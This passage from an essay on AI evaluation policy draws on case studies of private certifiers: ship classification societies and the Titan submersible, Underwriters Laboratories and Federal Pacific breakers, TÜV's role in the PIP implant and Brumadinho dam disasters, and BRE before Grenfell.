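| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% |
| Isthmus Bureau of Shipping | 214 | 7 | 3.3% |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too wide to be luck, so an insurer or flag state has good reason to be wary of the last three societies. The official ratings are much less useful for comparing the large societies. They start from an allowance of detentions in 2 per cent of inspections. To earn the top rating, a society with N inspections must have fewer than roughly 0.02N − 0.5 − 1.645√(0.02 × 0.98 × N) detentions, where the square-root term allows for chance. ABS had five detentions against a limit of 107, and even Nippon Kaiji Kyokai had only 42 against a limit of 156.

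A large society could therefore get several times worse without losing its top rating. The Paris MoU reports a measurable decline in the quality of certain societies, based on a rise in serious defects for which they were responsible, but says this has not yet affected the rankings.

The rates also depend on more than the surveyors' work. Careful owners may prefer strict societies, in which case a low rate partly reflects the clients. Inspectors must judge whether a defect existed at the last survey or is the crew's fault, and they mostly find defects that are visible on a short port visit. Faulty fire doors are among the most common deficiencies they record, but they would probably have missed the corrosion inside the Erika's ballast tanks. Some substandard ships avoid these inspections by passing through European waters without calling at a port.

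Even so, detentions can give useful warnings. In 1997 the Prestige was on an internal ABS watch list of ships that port states had detained more than once, and ABS urged its surveyors to take extra care with those ships. Kalkar and colleagues propose re-examining a random sample of AI evaluations. This could produce a similar record for AI certifiers, and random sampling would avoid some of these biases.

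### The Titan, which no society classed

The Titan was a submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. It imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board. No classification society had classed it and no state had registered or inspected it, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025).

Titan's operator, OceanGate, had begun more conventionally with the Antipodes, a submersible that ABS classed and the Coast Guard designated a research vessel. When Coast Guard officers objected to paying passengers, the company began calling them "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists".

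Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, avoided any outside review of the Titan. He claimed that classification societies impeded innovation and that regulators were not at his technical level. In 2017 an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist told him that the planned dives would be illegal. The employee said Rush answered that he would register the Titan in the Bahamas and dive in international waters, and that he would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard confronted him.

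Rush had a point that classification can slow innovation. An ABS engineer told the investigators that pressure hulls for depths beyond 1,000 metres were typically spheres, which spread the load evenly but usually hold no more than three people. OceanGate wanted room for five, so it built a cylinder, and used carbon fibre to save weight. A classification society would probably have demanded long and expensive tests, or refused. Lloyd's Register had been slow to accept steel hulls in the 1860s, though steel proved to be an excellent material.

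The Titan's hull was poor, and OceanGate had plenty of warning. It had already scrapped one hull because of damage. The replacement made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before carrying passengers to the Titanic. In July 2022, on dive 80, people on board heard a loud bang as the submersible neared the surface, and the hull's strain readings changed afterwards. OceanGate never properly analysed those readings. It then left the Titan outdoors for most of a Canadian winter. The hull failed on dive 88. Had the Titan been classed, its classification society could have demanded an inspection after the bang and suspended the vessel's class until the society was satisfied.

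People inside the company had little chance of stopping Rush. He fired his director of operations in 2018, shortly after the director inspected the first hull and raised safety concerns. A whistleblower complained to the federal workplace safety agency that year, but the agency did not investigate in time. The Coast Guard's investigators considered this a missed opportunity to intervene before OceanGate tested the hull.

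OceanGate raised its money from private investors and from passengers, who paid up to $250,000 each, so it seems to have avoided most of the pressure that insurers, lenders and charterers put on ordinary shipowners. The law also had gaps. The main treaty on ship safety applies to passenger ships only if they carry more than 12 passengers, and the international guidelines for passenger submersibles are voluntary. The Coast Guard's guidance dated from 1993 and relied on classification societies such as ABS to certify pressure hulls.

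Ball's scheme for AI would also be voluntary. Its legal protection might attract most developers, but a founder as sure of his own judgment as Rush could decline to join.

The Coast Guard's investigators made 17 recommendations to strengthen oversight of submersibles, improve coordination between federal agencies and close gaps in international policy, according to HSToday's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation Releases Report on Titan Submersible Disaster*. They singled out the research-vessel designation as a loophole that needed stricter oversight, and wanted the Coast Guard to work with the International Maritime Organization on rules for passenger submersibles in international waters. The Scuba News' *OceanGate's Failures Led to Titan Tragedy, Says U.S. Coast Guard Report* (2025) explained that the head of the Coast Guard then had to decide which recommendations to adopt.

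Two other inquiries found the rules inadequate. The National Transportation Safety Board (2025), which investigates US transport accidents, criticised the voluntary guidance and the American regulations. gCaptain reported that the board wanted the international guidelines made mandatory. In June 2026 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* added six recommendations on oversight and standards.

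## Underwriters Laboratories: from insurers' laboratory to listed company

Defenders of private certification for AI often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American organisation whose mark appears on billions of products. Builders, shops and householders generally trust the mark, even though manufacturers choose and pay UL. But UL earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, as the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in AI Frontiers.

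### From insurers to shareholders

At the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, fires kept breaking out in the cheap jute that covered the Palace of Electricity, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. The city's fire insurers turned to an electrical inspector, William Henry Merrill. Brady's *129 Years* says Merrill opened a small laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report on 24 March 1894. Insurers backed the laboratory because they paid when buildings burned, so a report that passed dangerous wiring could cost them far more than the test.

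During the first decades of the twentieth century, manufacturers' fees replaced the insurers' funding. In 1998 UL was still a not-for-profit organisation, but it relied on testing and service fees from its clients. More than 14 billion of its marks appeared on new products that year.

In 2012 UL moved its testing and certification into a for-profit company. In 2022 UL split into a research institute, a nonprofit that writes standards, and UL Solutions, the testing company. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* still describes the three as one "UL enterprise". UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024, when the standards nonprofit sold some of its shares in the company but kept control.

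Fathom wants the entities that set AI standards to be separate from those that test against them. UL now formally separates the two roles, but its standards body benefits financially when the testing company wins clients. In 2023 Brady both ran the research institute and chaired the standards body's board.

### How a product earns the mark

A circuit breaker cuts the power when a circuit carries too much current, before the wires get hot enough to start a fire. UL 489, UL's standard for household breakers, sets how quickly a breaker must trip at 135 and 200 per cent of its rated current. A 30-amp breaker therefore has to trip at 40.5 amps. If it holds until 44 amps, it works like a 40-amp breaker, and the wiring may be too thin for that.

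The manufacturer submits samples to UL. If they pass, UL "lists" the product and lets the manufacturer put the UL label on every unit it makes. UL's inspectors then visit the factory unannounced to check the production line and the manufacturer's own quality tests. If the product stops complying, UL can withdraw the listing, and the manufacturer must stop using the label.

A classification society sends a surveyor aboard every ship it classes, but UL never examines most of the units that carry its mark. The label on a circuit breaker is the manufacturer's own declaration, made with UL's permission.

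### A voluntary mark that became hard to avoid

No general federal law requires a UL label on household electrical goods, but most states and cities adopt some version of the National Electrical Code, a set of model rules from the private National Fire Protection Association. The association does not test or approve particular products, so local inspectors need another organization to do it. For decades they refused to pass installations without UL's approval. Many insurers and large retailers also asked for the UL mark.

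Federal workplace rules also gave UL an advantage. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required or implied that certain equipment had to be certified by UL or by Factory Mutual, a laboratory that belonged to a group of insurers. According to OSHA, other laboratories said they lost business as a result. In 1973 the agency had issued a procedure for recognising other laboratories, but it never put the procedure into practice.

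A legal settlement then committed OSHA to publish a new rule by March 1984. According to In Compliance's *Lenny and Goliath*, OSHA conceded that January that it had created a testing "duopoly" and had left the old procedure unused partly because of the cost. The new rule came four years late. OSHA's *Safety Testing* (1988) replaced the names of UL and Factory Mutual in 23 provisions with "nationally recognized testing laboratory", a title open to any laboratory that met the agency's criteria.

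The rule took effect on 13 June 1988. UL and Factory Mutual received temporary recognition for five years, after which UL had to apply for renewal (Federal Register, 1995). By the end of 1989 OSHA had also recognised two American rivals, MET and ETL. The US arm of the German company TÜV Rheinland followed in 1995.

OSHA's recognition is a form of accreditation. It requires laboratories to be independent of manufacturers, but manufacturers can still choose and pay them. UL's rivals commonly test against its published standards, so, like the large classification societies, they cannot openly offer an easier standard. Certifier shopping is still possible, and experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that it matters.

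When OSHA reviewed UL and Factory Mutual in 1993 and 1994, it found that both had long accepted test data from other sources. Some of their procedures for doing so were more than thirty years old, and OSHA described the procedures as mature and functioning. But UL's experience with one manufacturer had already shown that relying on other people's tests could go badly wrong.

### Federal Pacific's circuit breakers

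Federal Pacific Electric sold a cheap line of circuit breakers called Stab-Lok from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s. Jesse Aronstein, an engineer who tested the breakers for the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and later campaigned for their replacement, estimated that electricians installed them in more than 20 million homes.

According to *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* (Aronstein, 2024), Federal Pacific's staff tested these breakers at the company's own facilities while a UL inspector watched, and UL did no independent testing for either the original listing or the later checks.

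In autumn 1979 UL withdrew nearly 400 of Federal Pacific's circuit-breaker labels. It had changed its test procedures after the CPSC became concerned about fires, according to a 1980 Business Week article reproduced in CPSC's *Log of Meeting* (2008). Reliance Electric had bought Federal Pacific that March for $345 million. Reliance said it was first told that the delisting was routine, but stopped believing this by May 1980 because sales had fallen so far. In June it went to court to undo the purchase or recover the price, accusing Federal Pacific of deceptive testing. A CPSC engineer who had once worked for UL suggested that Federal Pacific might have rigged its test equipment to mislead UL's inspectors.

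UL's general counsel said there was no evidence that the breakers posed a substantial hazard. He would not confirm publicly that UL had delisted them, because UL's relationship with its client was "proprietary". Householders who had relied on the label needed that information even though they were not UL's client.

Reliance also reported a possible defect to the CPSC, which began its own investigation, focusing mainly on double-pole breakers, the kind that supply a clothes dryer or an electric oven. In the Commission's laboratory, 20 of 27 failed to trip at 135 per cent of their rated current. A contractor, Aronstein's employer at the time, tested another 122. About half failed at 135 per cent when the current ran through one side of the breaker, and a quarter when it ran through both. After 500 flips of the switch, a tenth failed even at 200 per cent on one side. Some jammed and would not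 trip at any current.

Reliance answered that the breakers would trip reliably at most overloads unless someone had operated them in a repetitive, abusive way. It said that the remaining failures involved currents too low to heat household wiring dangerously. In March 1983 the CPSC closed the investigation without accepting or rejecting this defence (CPSC 1983). Testing it properly would have cost several million dollars, and the Commission's entire budget that year was $34 million. Some inspectors and estate agents took the announcement to mean that the breakers were safe. In 2011 the CPSC added a note correcting that impression.

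Later tests weakened Reliance's defence. Aronstein and a colleague collected 718 double-pole Stab-Lok breakers, mostly from homes, and found that about 8 per cent jammed or failed to trip at twice their rated current. The breakers were old by then, and the owners who sent them in may not have been typical, but the jamming did not occur only in laboratories.

Reliance meanwhile sued to stop the CPSC from releasing its test records. In 1989 a district court rejected the company's claim that the Commission had disowned its results. On appeal, more than a decade after UL withdrew the labels, *Reliance Electric Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Randolph, 1991) sent part of the dispute back for further explanation from the Commission.

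The first legal finding of fraud took even longer. In a March 1982 securities filing, reproduced in Friedman's *FPE Fraud SEC Report*, Reliance, which wanted its money back, alleged that Federal Pacific had used deceptive practices "for many years" to secure UL listings. In 2002, a New Jersey judge held that Federal Pacific had "knowingly and purposefully" distributed breakers that it had not tested to the standards on their labels. In a court-ordered notice, homeowners were told that the company had cheated to get UL's approval, according to InspectAPedia's *FPE Federal Pacific Electric class action lawsuit settlement notice*. The case ended in 2008 with payments of $500 to original owners in New Jersey.

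Withdrawing the listings had stopped most sales but did not remove the breakers already installed in buildings. UL restored the listings in the early 1980s, and Federal Pacific resumed production under closer supervision, marking the new breakers with pink labels and white dots. Of 428 that Aronstein later examined, 53 failed to trip at 135 per cent, though only one jammed. Age may explain some of those failures, but in 2017 he bought 17 new double-pole replacement breakers of another brand, listed by UL's competitor ETL, and 12 failed the same test. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to think that opening the market to competing laboratories solved the problem.

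Aronstein estimates that defective Federal Pacific breakers account for about 2,800 fires and 13 deaths a year. He calculated these figures by combining failure rates with national fire statistics, so they could be far from the true numbers. There is hardly any direct count, because investigators look for what started a fire and seldom establish whether a breaker should have stopped it.

It is hard to say how much of this to blame on UL's funding. A laboratory funded by insurers could also have been deceived if it had let the manufacturer run the tests. UL did eventually take severe action against a paying client, although only after a public agency prompted it. The choice of what to examine seems to have mattered more than the source of funding. An AI evaluator who watches a developer run tests on the developer's own computers would take a similar risk.

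### Buyers, neighbours and insurers

Weil argues that client-pays still works for UL because the people who buy electrical goods are usually the people those goods might harm. Buyers want safe products, so manufacturers want a rigorous test. This argument has some force even when a fire spreads, because faulty wiring usually burns the owner's home first, and an owner who pays for a better breaker also protects the neighbours. The owner may spend too little, having no reason to count the neighbours' losses, but everyone's interests are still aligned.

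However, the argument depends on the people at risk choosing the product. Builders and electricians usually choose circuit breakers, and Stab-Lok sold well because it was cheap. The difference between buyer and occupant also hurt the CPSC in a 1982 case about aluminium house wiring. Aronstein explains that the courts would not treat the wiring as a consumer product unless a substantial share of new-home buyers hired the electrician themselves.

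Occupants also can't easily tell a good breaker from a bad one, because most breakers never have to trip and a jammed one still supplies electricity. Market demand is probably a better safeguard against faults that owners notice, such as a shock from a kettle, than against the silent failure of a safety device.

The New Jersey court ruled that people who bought a house with the breakers already installed could not sue under the state's consumer fraud law, because Federal Pacific had not made its false claims to them. These buyers faced the same danger as the first owners and had even less influence over the manufacturer.

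A bad breaker can harm neighbours, who had no say in buying it. According to a 1999 email in the CPSC's file, a Federal Pacific breaker failed to trip during a short circuit in an apartment, and the fire left five homes uninhabitable. The account is unverified, but it describes an ordinary way for this to happen.

Fire insurers come closer to representing everyone at risk. Together, the insurers of the houses on a street pay for damage to the house where a fire starts and to the houses it reaches, so the companies that backed Merrill in 1894 had a reason to care about both. Insurers still covered fire losses when UL listed Stab-Lok breakers, but by then manufacturers were paying for the tests.

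With frontier AI, the people harmed are much less likely to be the buyers, which is one reason Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. A homeowner with a defective breaker risks losing the house, but a business that uses an AI model may lose nothing when the same model helps someone attack a hospital.

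## Certificates from two TÜV companies: PIP breast implants and the Brumadinho dam

TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or "technical inspection association". In January 1865 a steam boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery, and a year later boiler owners in the region founded a society to inspect and insure their boilers, an idea they took from England. The society did so well that the state gave up its own inspections, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*. In 1872 owners in Elberfeld and Barmen formed a similar association, which grew into TÜV Rheinland.

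These owners paid for inspections of their own boilers, much as shipowners now pay classification societies. But a burst boiler could wreck its owner's factory, so the owners had good reason to want the engineers to find any cracks. The associations later took on public duties, such as testing whether cars were roadworthy, and became international companies that certify other firms' products for a fee. Many of their clients have much less to lose from a bad certificate than the people who rely on it.

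TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD are separate companies. TÜV Rheinland certified a French manufacturer that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD declared a mining dam stable four months before it collapsed and killed about 270 people.

### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants at La Seyne-sur-Mer in the south of France. Its approved design specified a medical silicone gel, but it filled many implants with a cheaper gel that no one had approved for use in the body. French authorities discovered this in 2010. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

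These implants could go on sale in the EU without a government agency's approval. The manufacturer declared that its product met the legal requirements, and a private certifier designated by an EU country, called a notified body, checked the basis for that declaration. The manufacturer chose and paid the notified body, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland.

According to the National Law Review, TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality management system, examined the design of the implants, and monitored the company after the implants went on sale. A quality management system is a set of procedures for buying materials, making and testing the product, and handling complaints. An auditor can establish that the procedures exist and that the records match them without opening an implant. PIP's design file described the approved gel, and the inspectors saw a factory that appeared to use it.

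TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not inspect the company's business records or order tests on the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had told his staff to hide the evidence from the inspectors. A French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

A company can hide drums of silicone for a day more easily than it can falsify years of purchase records. PIP cannot have bought enough approved gel for all the implants it sold, so an auditor who compared its invoices with its sales figures would probably have noticed the shortfall. Federal Pacific deceived UL in a similar way, by controlling what the inspectors saw.

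### Two government inspections of the same factory

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected PIP's factory in May 2000 and sent Mas a warning letter about the company's saline-filled implants on 22 June. The FDA called the implants "adulterated" and cited at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice, according to Trade Arabia's *FDA warned PIP on breast implants in 2000* (2011). It also warned that the faults might be symptoms of "serious underlying problems" in PIP's manufacturing and quality assurance, according to Medical Xpress' *US warned French implant maker as far back as 2000* (2011).

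The FDA was inspecting a different product and did not discover the silicone fraud, so its inspection does not prove that a government agency would have caught PIP. But quality assurance was what TÜV Rheinland was supposed to be checking at the same site. The FDA, which had no contract to lose, issued a severe public warning after one visit, while TÜV Rheinland kept renewing its approval for another decade.

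Public inspectors can also miss hidden drums when they visit by appointment. Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, sent its own staff to PIP's factory for three days in November 2003, according to its *Conformity Assessment Audit Deficiency Report*. PIP's silicone implants nevertheless stayed on the Australian market until 2010.

### Patients sue the certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). She argued that unannounced visits, product tests and a proper inspection of the business records could have exposed PIP and kept its implants off the market.

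Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what the medical devices directive required. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to do any of the things Schmitt listed. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take the steps needed to find out.

This duty is weak because a certifier that examines very little will seldom find evidence that obliges it to examine more. It is also unclear what would have counted as such evidence. The FDA's letter concerned the saline implants, but a careful auditor might have treated it as a reason to look harder at everything the factory made.

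Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court did confirm that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from them. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

French courts have been harder on TÜV Rheinland, though not consistently. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon found the company liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment in 2015. France's Cour de cassation quashed the appeal ruling in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. As with the classification societies, a certifier's risk of liability depended heavily on where the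 victims sued.

### Stricter rules and fewer certifiers

The European Commission had recommended unannounced audits in 2013, after the scandal. The Schmitt ruling then cast doubt on whether notified bodies had to carry them out, as Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted two months after the ruling, settled the question by requiring notified bodies to visit each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and normally to test samples of its devices.

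The regulation also changed how notified bodies are approved. National authorities used to designate them largely on their own, so a country could approve a weak one whose certificates were valid throughout the EU. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join each assessment.

Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, but certifier shopping is now harder. They may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and they must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. If a manufacturer withdraws before a decision, the notified body must tell the others. Unlike IACS's transfer rule for ships, these rules also apply to a manufacturer that leaves because it expects to fail.

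These reforms left too few notified bodies to certify devices on time. The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices before the scandal. Only about 20 had won approval under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021, and there were still about 50 in 2025. Manufacturers waited so long for certificates that hospitals risked losing devices they had used safely for years. In 2023 the EU gave many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, in part by ending the fixed five-year limit on certificates.

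Some of the lost certifiers were presumably weak and should have closed. But demanding much more of certifiers while reducing their number was bound to create a queue. The same could easily happen in AI, which has far fewer qualified evaluators to begin with.

### A dam with little margin

Dam I, at the Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine near Brumadinho in south-eastern Brazil, held about 12 million cubic metres of tailings, the wet waste from processing ore. Work began in the 1970s, and later extensions raised the dam to 86 metres. Each extension rested partly on the tailings behind the previous one. This method is cheap, but the wall's stability then depends on the strength of the waste. The mining company Vale had been responsible for the site since 2003.

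Vale had to file regular declarations of the dam's stability with the state environmental agency and the national mining regulator. It hired outside engineers to do the studies and sign the declarations. State rules required these auditors to be independent, which meant they could not be on the mining company's staff but could still depend on its contracts.

The fullest account of what followed is the charge sheet that the state prosecutors, the Ministério Público de Minas Gerais, filed in January 2020. The defendants dispute it, but it quotes many of the emails, contracts and technical notes at length.

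Engineers express a slope's margin against collapse as a safety factor:

safety factor = strength available ÷ strength needed to hold the slope up

A safety factor of exactly 1 means that the slope is about to fail. Engineers want a factor well above 1 because they can only estimate the strength of the material from samples. At 1.3, the dam stands unless the true strength is at least 23 per cent below the estimate, but at 1.06 a shortfall of 6 per cent is enough to bring it down.

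The main danger at Dam I was liquefaction. Wet tailings behave like a solid while their grains press against one another. If loose grains suddenly shift closer together and the water between them can't escape, the water takes the load and the whole mass can flow like a liquid. Engineers therefore calculate one safety factor using the tailings' peak strength, before they liquefy, and another using the strength that remains afterwards.

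| Condition | Minimum | Result in 2017 | Revised result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak strength | 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Strength after liquefaction | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The second row is more frightening because once part of the dam liquefied, the tailings would have less than half the strength needed to hold up the slope. A local failure would then spread and the whole dam would collapse.

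Vale's consultants also estimated the annual chance of a collapse at 3 in 10,000 from liquefaction and 2 in 10,000 from internal erosion, in which seeping water carries material out of the dam. Vale's limit was 1 in 10,000 for each. A separate study estimated that the worst kind of collapse would kill 215 people.

### How Vale replaced a reluctant consultant

In February 2017 Vale hired the Brazilian engineering firm Potamos and TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary to assess the risks at 13 dams. Potamos handled the liquefaction study for Dam I. On 16 November it presented the safety factor of 1.06 to a panel of international experts convened by Vale, and the panel recommended a minimum of 1.3.

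Potamos and TÜV SÜD then discussed remedies with Vale. Potamos suggested building a berm, a bank of earth or rock against the foot of the dam, which would have raised the factor to about 1.3. TÜV SÜD suggested drilling long horizontal drains to lower the water level. Vale decided to install drains and gradually dig out the tailings. In January 2018 Potamos warned in writing that this plan would not make the dam safe enough in the short term.

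The prosecutors say that Vale's staff were meanwhile pressing Potamos to change its method so that the dam would score better. Maria Regina Moretti, the firm's geotechnical specialist, told investigators that she had refused to alter the strength figure because she had no new data to justify a change. After Potamos objected to Vale's draft minutes of a meeting, her directors told her in April 2018 that the firm would stop working on Dam I and that TÜV SÜD would continue alone. Moretti said she would not have certified the dam then, and still would not after reading TÜV SÜD's revised study.

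Potamos was a consultant whose study an auditor would have relied on, and TÜV SÜD had been its partner for more than a year. The dam's official auditor was another firm, Tractebel, which signed declarations in August 2017 and March 2018. According to the prosecutors, Vale showed Tractebel only older studies with factors above 1.3, concealed the result of 1.06, and later retaliated against Tractebel as well. Some news reports simplified this story. Fox News (2019), for example, reported that Vale fired two auditing firms that refused to certify the dam and then hired TÜV SÜD.

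Prosecutors also alleged that Vale had a "recurrent practice" of pressing inspectors into approving dams that broke the technical rules, and that it had replaced external auditors more than once, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Vale's executives apologised for the disaster but did not accept responsibility, saying that the company's installations met the industry's highest standards.

Vale had a strong reason to want Dam I certified. At least ten of its dams exceeded its own limit for the probability of failure, and in June 2018 Dam I was only eighth on the list. A refusal to certify Dam I would have raised questions about the others. The prosecutors argue that Vale had to choose between admitting the problem, which was certain to damage its reputation immediately, and not admitting it, which risked a disaster that might never happen.

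### A lower pass mark

In May 2018, a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote to colleagues that the study was nearly finished and that Dam I would apparently not reach 1.3. Strictly speaking, he wrote, they could not sign, and the mine would have to stop work at once. He expected Vale to pressure them, as it always did, and ask whether they would sign if the dam failed the test. Fox News reported another email, sent two days later, in which the writer said that the results left the firm "in a very vulnerable position".

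The new calculation produced a factor of 1.09. When the engineer sent it to Vale, he apologised for not having better figures. A Vale manager acknowledged that TÜV SÜD had made a great effort but said the result could not have been different.

TÜV SÜD then changed the safety factor it required. In its September 2018 audit, quoted in World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019), it argued that a factor above 1.05 covered possible error in the calculation method. It concluded that Dam I was stable against liquefaction if the tailings had their average strength.

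This confuses two kinds of error. Different ways of calculating the stability of the same slope may disagree by a few per cent, and 1.05 might well allow for that. But it leaves no margin if the tailings are weaker than the samples suggest, or if the dam holds more water than the instruments show. Both were serious doubts at Dam I, because Potamos had found no historical information on the internal drainage and no proper control over how earlier operators had deposited the tailings.

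The audit cited a 2015 paper in which two engineers compared methods of calculating slope stability. According to the prosecutors, the paper did not propose 1.05 as a safe minimum for a dam, and one of the engineers told the Wall Street Journal that he was perplexed that anyone could read it that way. In the same period, TÜV SÜD applied the usual minimum of 1.3 to at least five other Vale dams, all of which passed. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for using a lower minimum only for a dam that would not have met the usual one.

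The choice of threshold was harder to expose than a falsified measurement would have been, because the calculation was roughly right. The report did disclose the threshold, so an official with the time and expertise to read it could have objected. But the regulators received a declaration that the dam was stable, and apparently nobody in government questioned the number behind it. A frontier AI evaluator could likewise report a model's score accurately and still pass the model by choosing a convenient limit, which is a reason for someone else to set the limit before the test.

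TÜV SÜD was also advising Vale on how to manage the dam it was auditing. Its auditing contracts were worth less than R$3 million, and its consulting contracts more than R$15 million. The largest, worth R$10.7 million, was dated 15 May 2018, the last day of the email exchange about whether to sign. The timing does not prove a bargain, because a contract of that size takes time to negotiate, but the engineers must have known how much work depended on Vale's goodwill.

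TÜV SÜD signed declarations in June and September 2018. On 11 June, while contractors were drilling the fifteenth drain, water began carrying material out of the dam, and Vale stopped the drilling. The prosecutors say Vale did nothing effective to strengthen the dam in the seven months before the collapse. In November, someone at TÜV SÜD wrote in an email that the dam had "a liquefaction problem". The dam liquefied and collapsed at about 12.28 pm on 25 January 2019, burying workers at the mine and people living below it.

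### The trials, nearly eight years later

Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD. They also charged Vale and TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary with environmental crimes. *Vale–Tüv Süd collusion said to have caused tragedy in Brumadinho* (Rodrigues, 2020) reported the central allegation, that both companies knew the dam's condition was critical and kept this from the authorities and the public. Court hearings did not begin until 23 February 2026, according to ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin that supports the victims.

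Munich prosecutors have been investigating a TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. As of 1 December 2026, they had not decided whether to charge him, and the time limit expires in January 2029, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*.

A civil case in Munich has gone further. About 1,500 survivors, relatives and others are demanding more than €600 million from TÜV SÜD. They argue that if its subsidiary had refused to sign the declarations, the authorities would have evacuated the area and workers would have stayed out of the mine. TÜV SÜD has always denied liability and says the declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. Its staff have compared a declaration to a photograph, because it records the dam's condition on one day and doesn't guarantee its condition afterwards. The comparison is less convincing here than it might be for an auditor who missed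 a later change, because the safety factor was already too low when the firm signed.

A settlement attempt failed in 2021. The court now wants to establish what a German engineer at TÜV SÜD knew and whether he could have judged the dam's stability from it, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*. His knowledge matters because the claimants are suing the German parent company, although a Brazilian subsidiary did the work. On 2 December 2026 the first witness, a Brazilian engineer, testified that colleagues had seen the German as a kind of superior (Knauth, 2026, *Unfall*). The claimants' lawyer said that Brazilian staff had presented their concerns to the German engineer and that the decision to certify followed immediately. The court has scheduled another hearing for 10 December.

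Even a very large award might not have deterred TÜV SÜD in 2018. By the consultants' estimates, the dam had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of collapsing in any year. At those odds, a €600 million award had an expected cost of €300,000 a year, while the firm's contracts with Vale were worth roughly €4 million in all. This calculation leaves out the damage to the firm's reputation and the risk of prison for its engineers, and the estimated chance of collapse may have been far too low. But the calculation suggests why liability alone is a poor check on rare disasters, especially when courts take most of a decade to decide who should pay.

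TÜV SÜD's reputation should have restrained it more than it did. Langenbucher fears that new AI certifiers will be lenient because they have little reputation to lose, but TÜV SÜD had more to lose than most. The BBC's *Brazil dam* describes it as a household name in Germany and "a byword for safety". The engineers who signed were working in São Paulo for one very large client, and they probably worried more about an email from that client than about the company's reputation in Munich.

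## Grenfell Tower and the privatised Building Research Establishment

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) was a British government laboratory until the government privatised it in 1997. It continued to advise the government on fire safety, but it now had to earn its income from contracts, including tests that manufacturers paid for. BRE devised the main British fire test for the outside walls of tall buildings and published the criteria for passing it. For many years no other organisation in the country could carry out the test.

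On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. Builders had recently covered the tower with insulation and new outer panels. A public inquiry found that the flames spread so fast mainly because the panels had cores of polyethylene, a plastic that acted as fuel. The foam insulation behind them made the fire worse. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes how both products came with certificates from supposedly independent bodies.

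### What the government learned from its own fire tests

BRE was still publicly owned in 1991, when fire spread up the outside of Knowsley Heights, a tower block on Merseyside. Its report on the fire missed important contributory factors. BRE later recognised that small laboratory tests could not predict how a whole wall would burn, but the inquiry found no evidence that it told the department responsible for building rules. The department relied on such tests for "Class 0", the main standard in its guidance for outer wall surfaces. BRE was not privatised until 1997, so commercial pressure can hardly explain all of this silence.

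In December 1999 a committee of MPs warned the government not to wait for a fatal fire before dealing with dangerous cladding. The government brought in a large-scale test, but only as an alternative to Class 0, which it left in place.

In 2001 the government had BRE, by then private, test a wall with aluminium panels that had polyethylene cores, the type later used at Grenfell. The inquiry called the results "striking". BRE failed to explain the danger clearly to the department. The department never published the results, and it did not find out how many buildings had such panels or warn the construction industry about them. Class 0 remained in the guidance until after the Grenfell fire.

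No manufacturer was paying for that test, so removing the client would not have helped. The department had written the guidance that the test discredited, and it had no fire scientists of its own to press the point. Privatisation made this worse, because the department told BRE to stick to the services in its contracts and not to volunteer policy advice. It also cut short BRE's investigation of a fatal fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block. Much depended on one fairly junior official, Brian Martin, who had first worked in the department on loan from BRE and repeatedly failed to pass warnings to his superiors. A government that left AI testing to private firms would likewise need its own experts, who could understand a bad result and had the standing to make ministers listen.

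### A fire test with hidden boards

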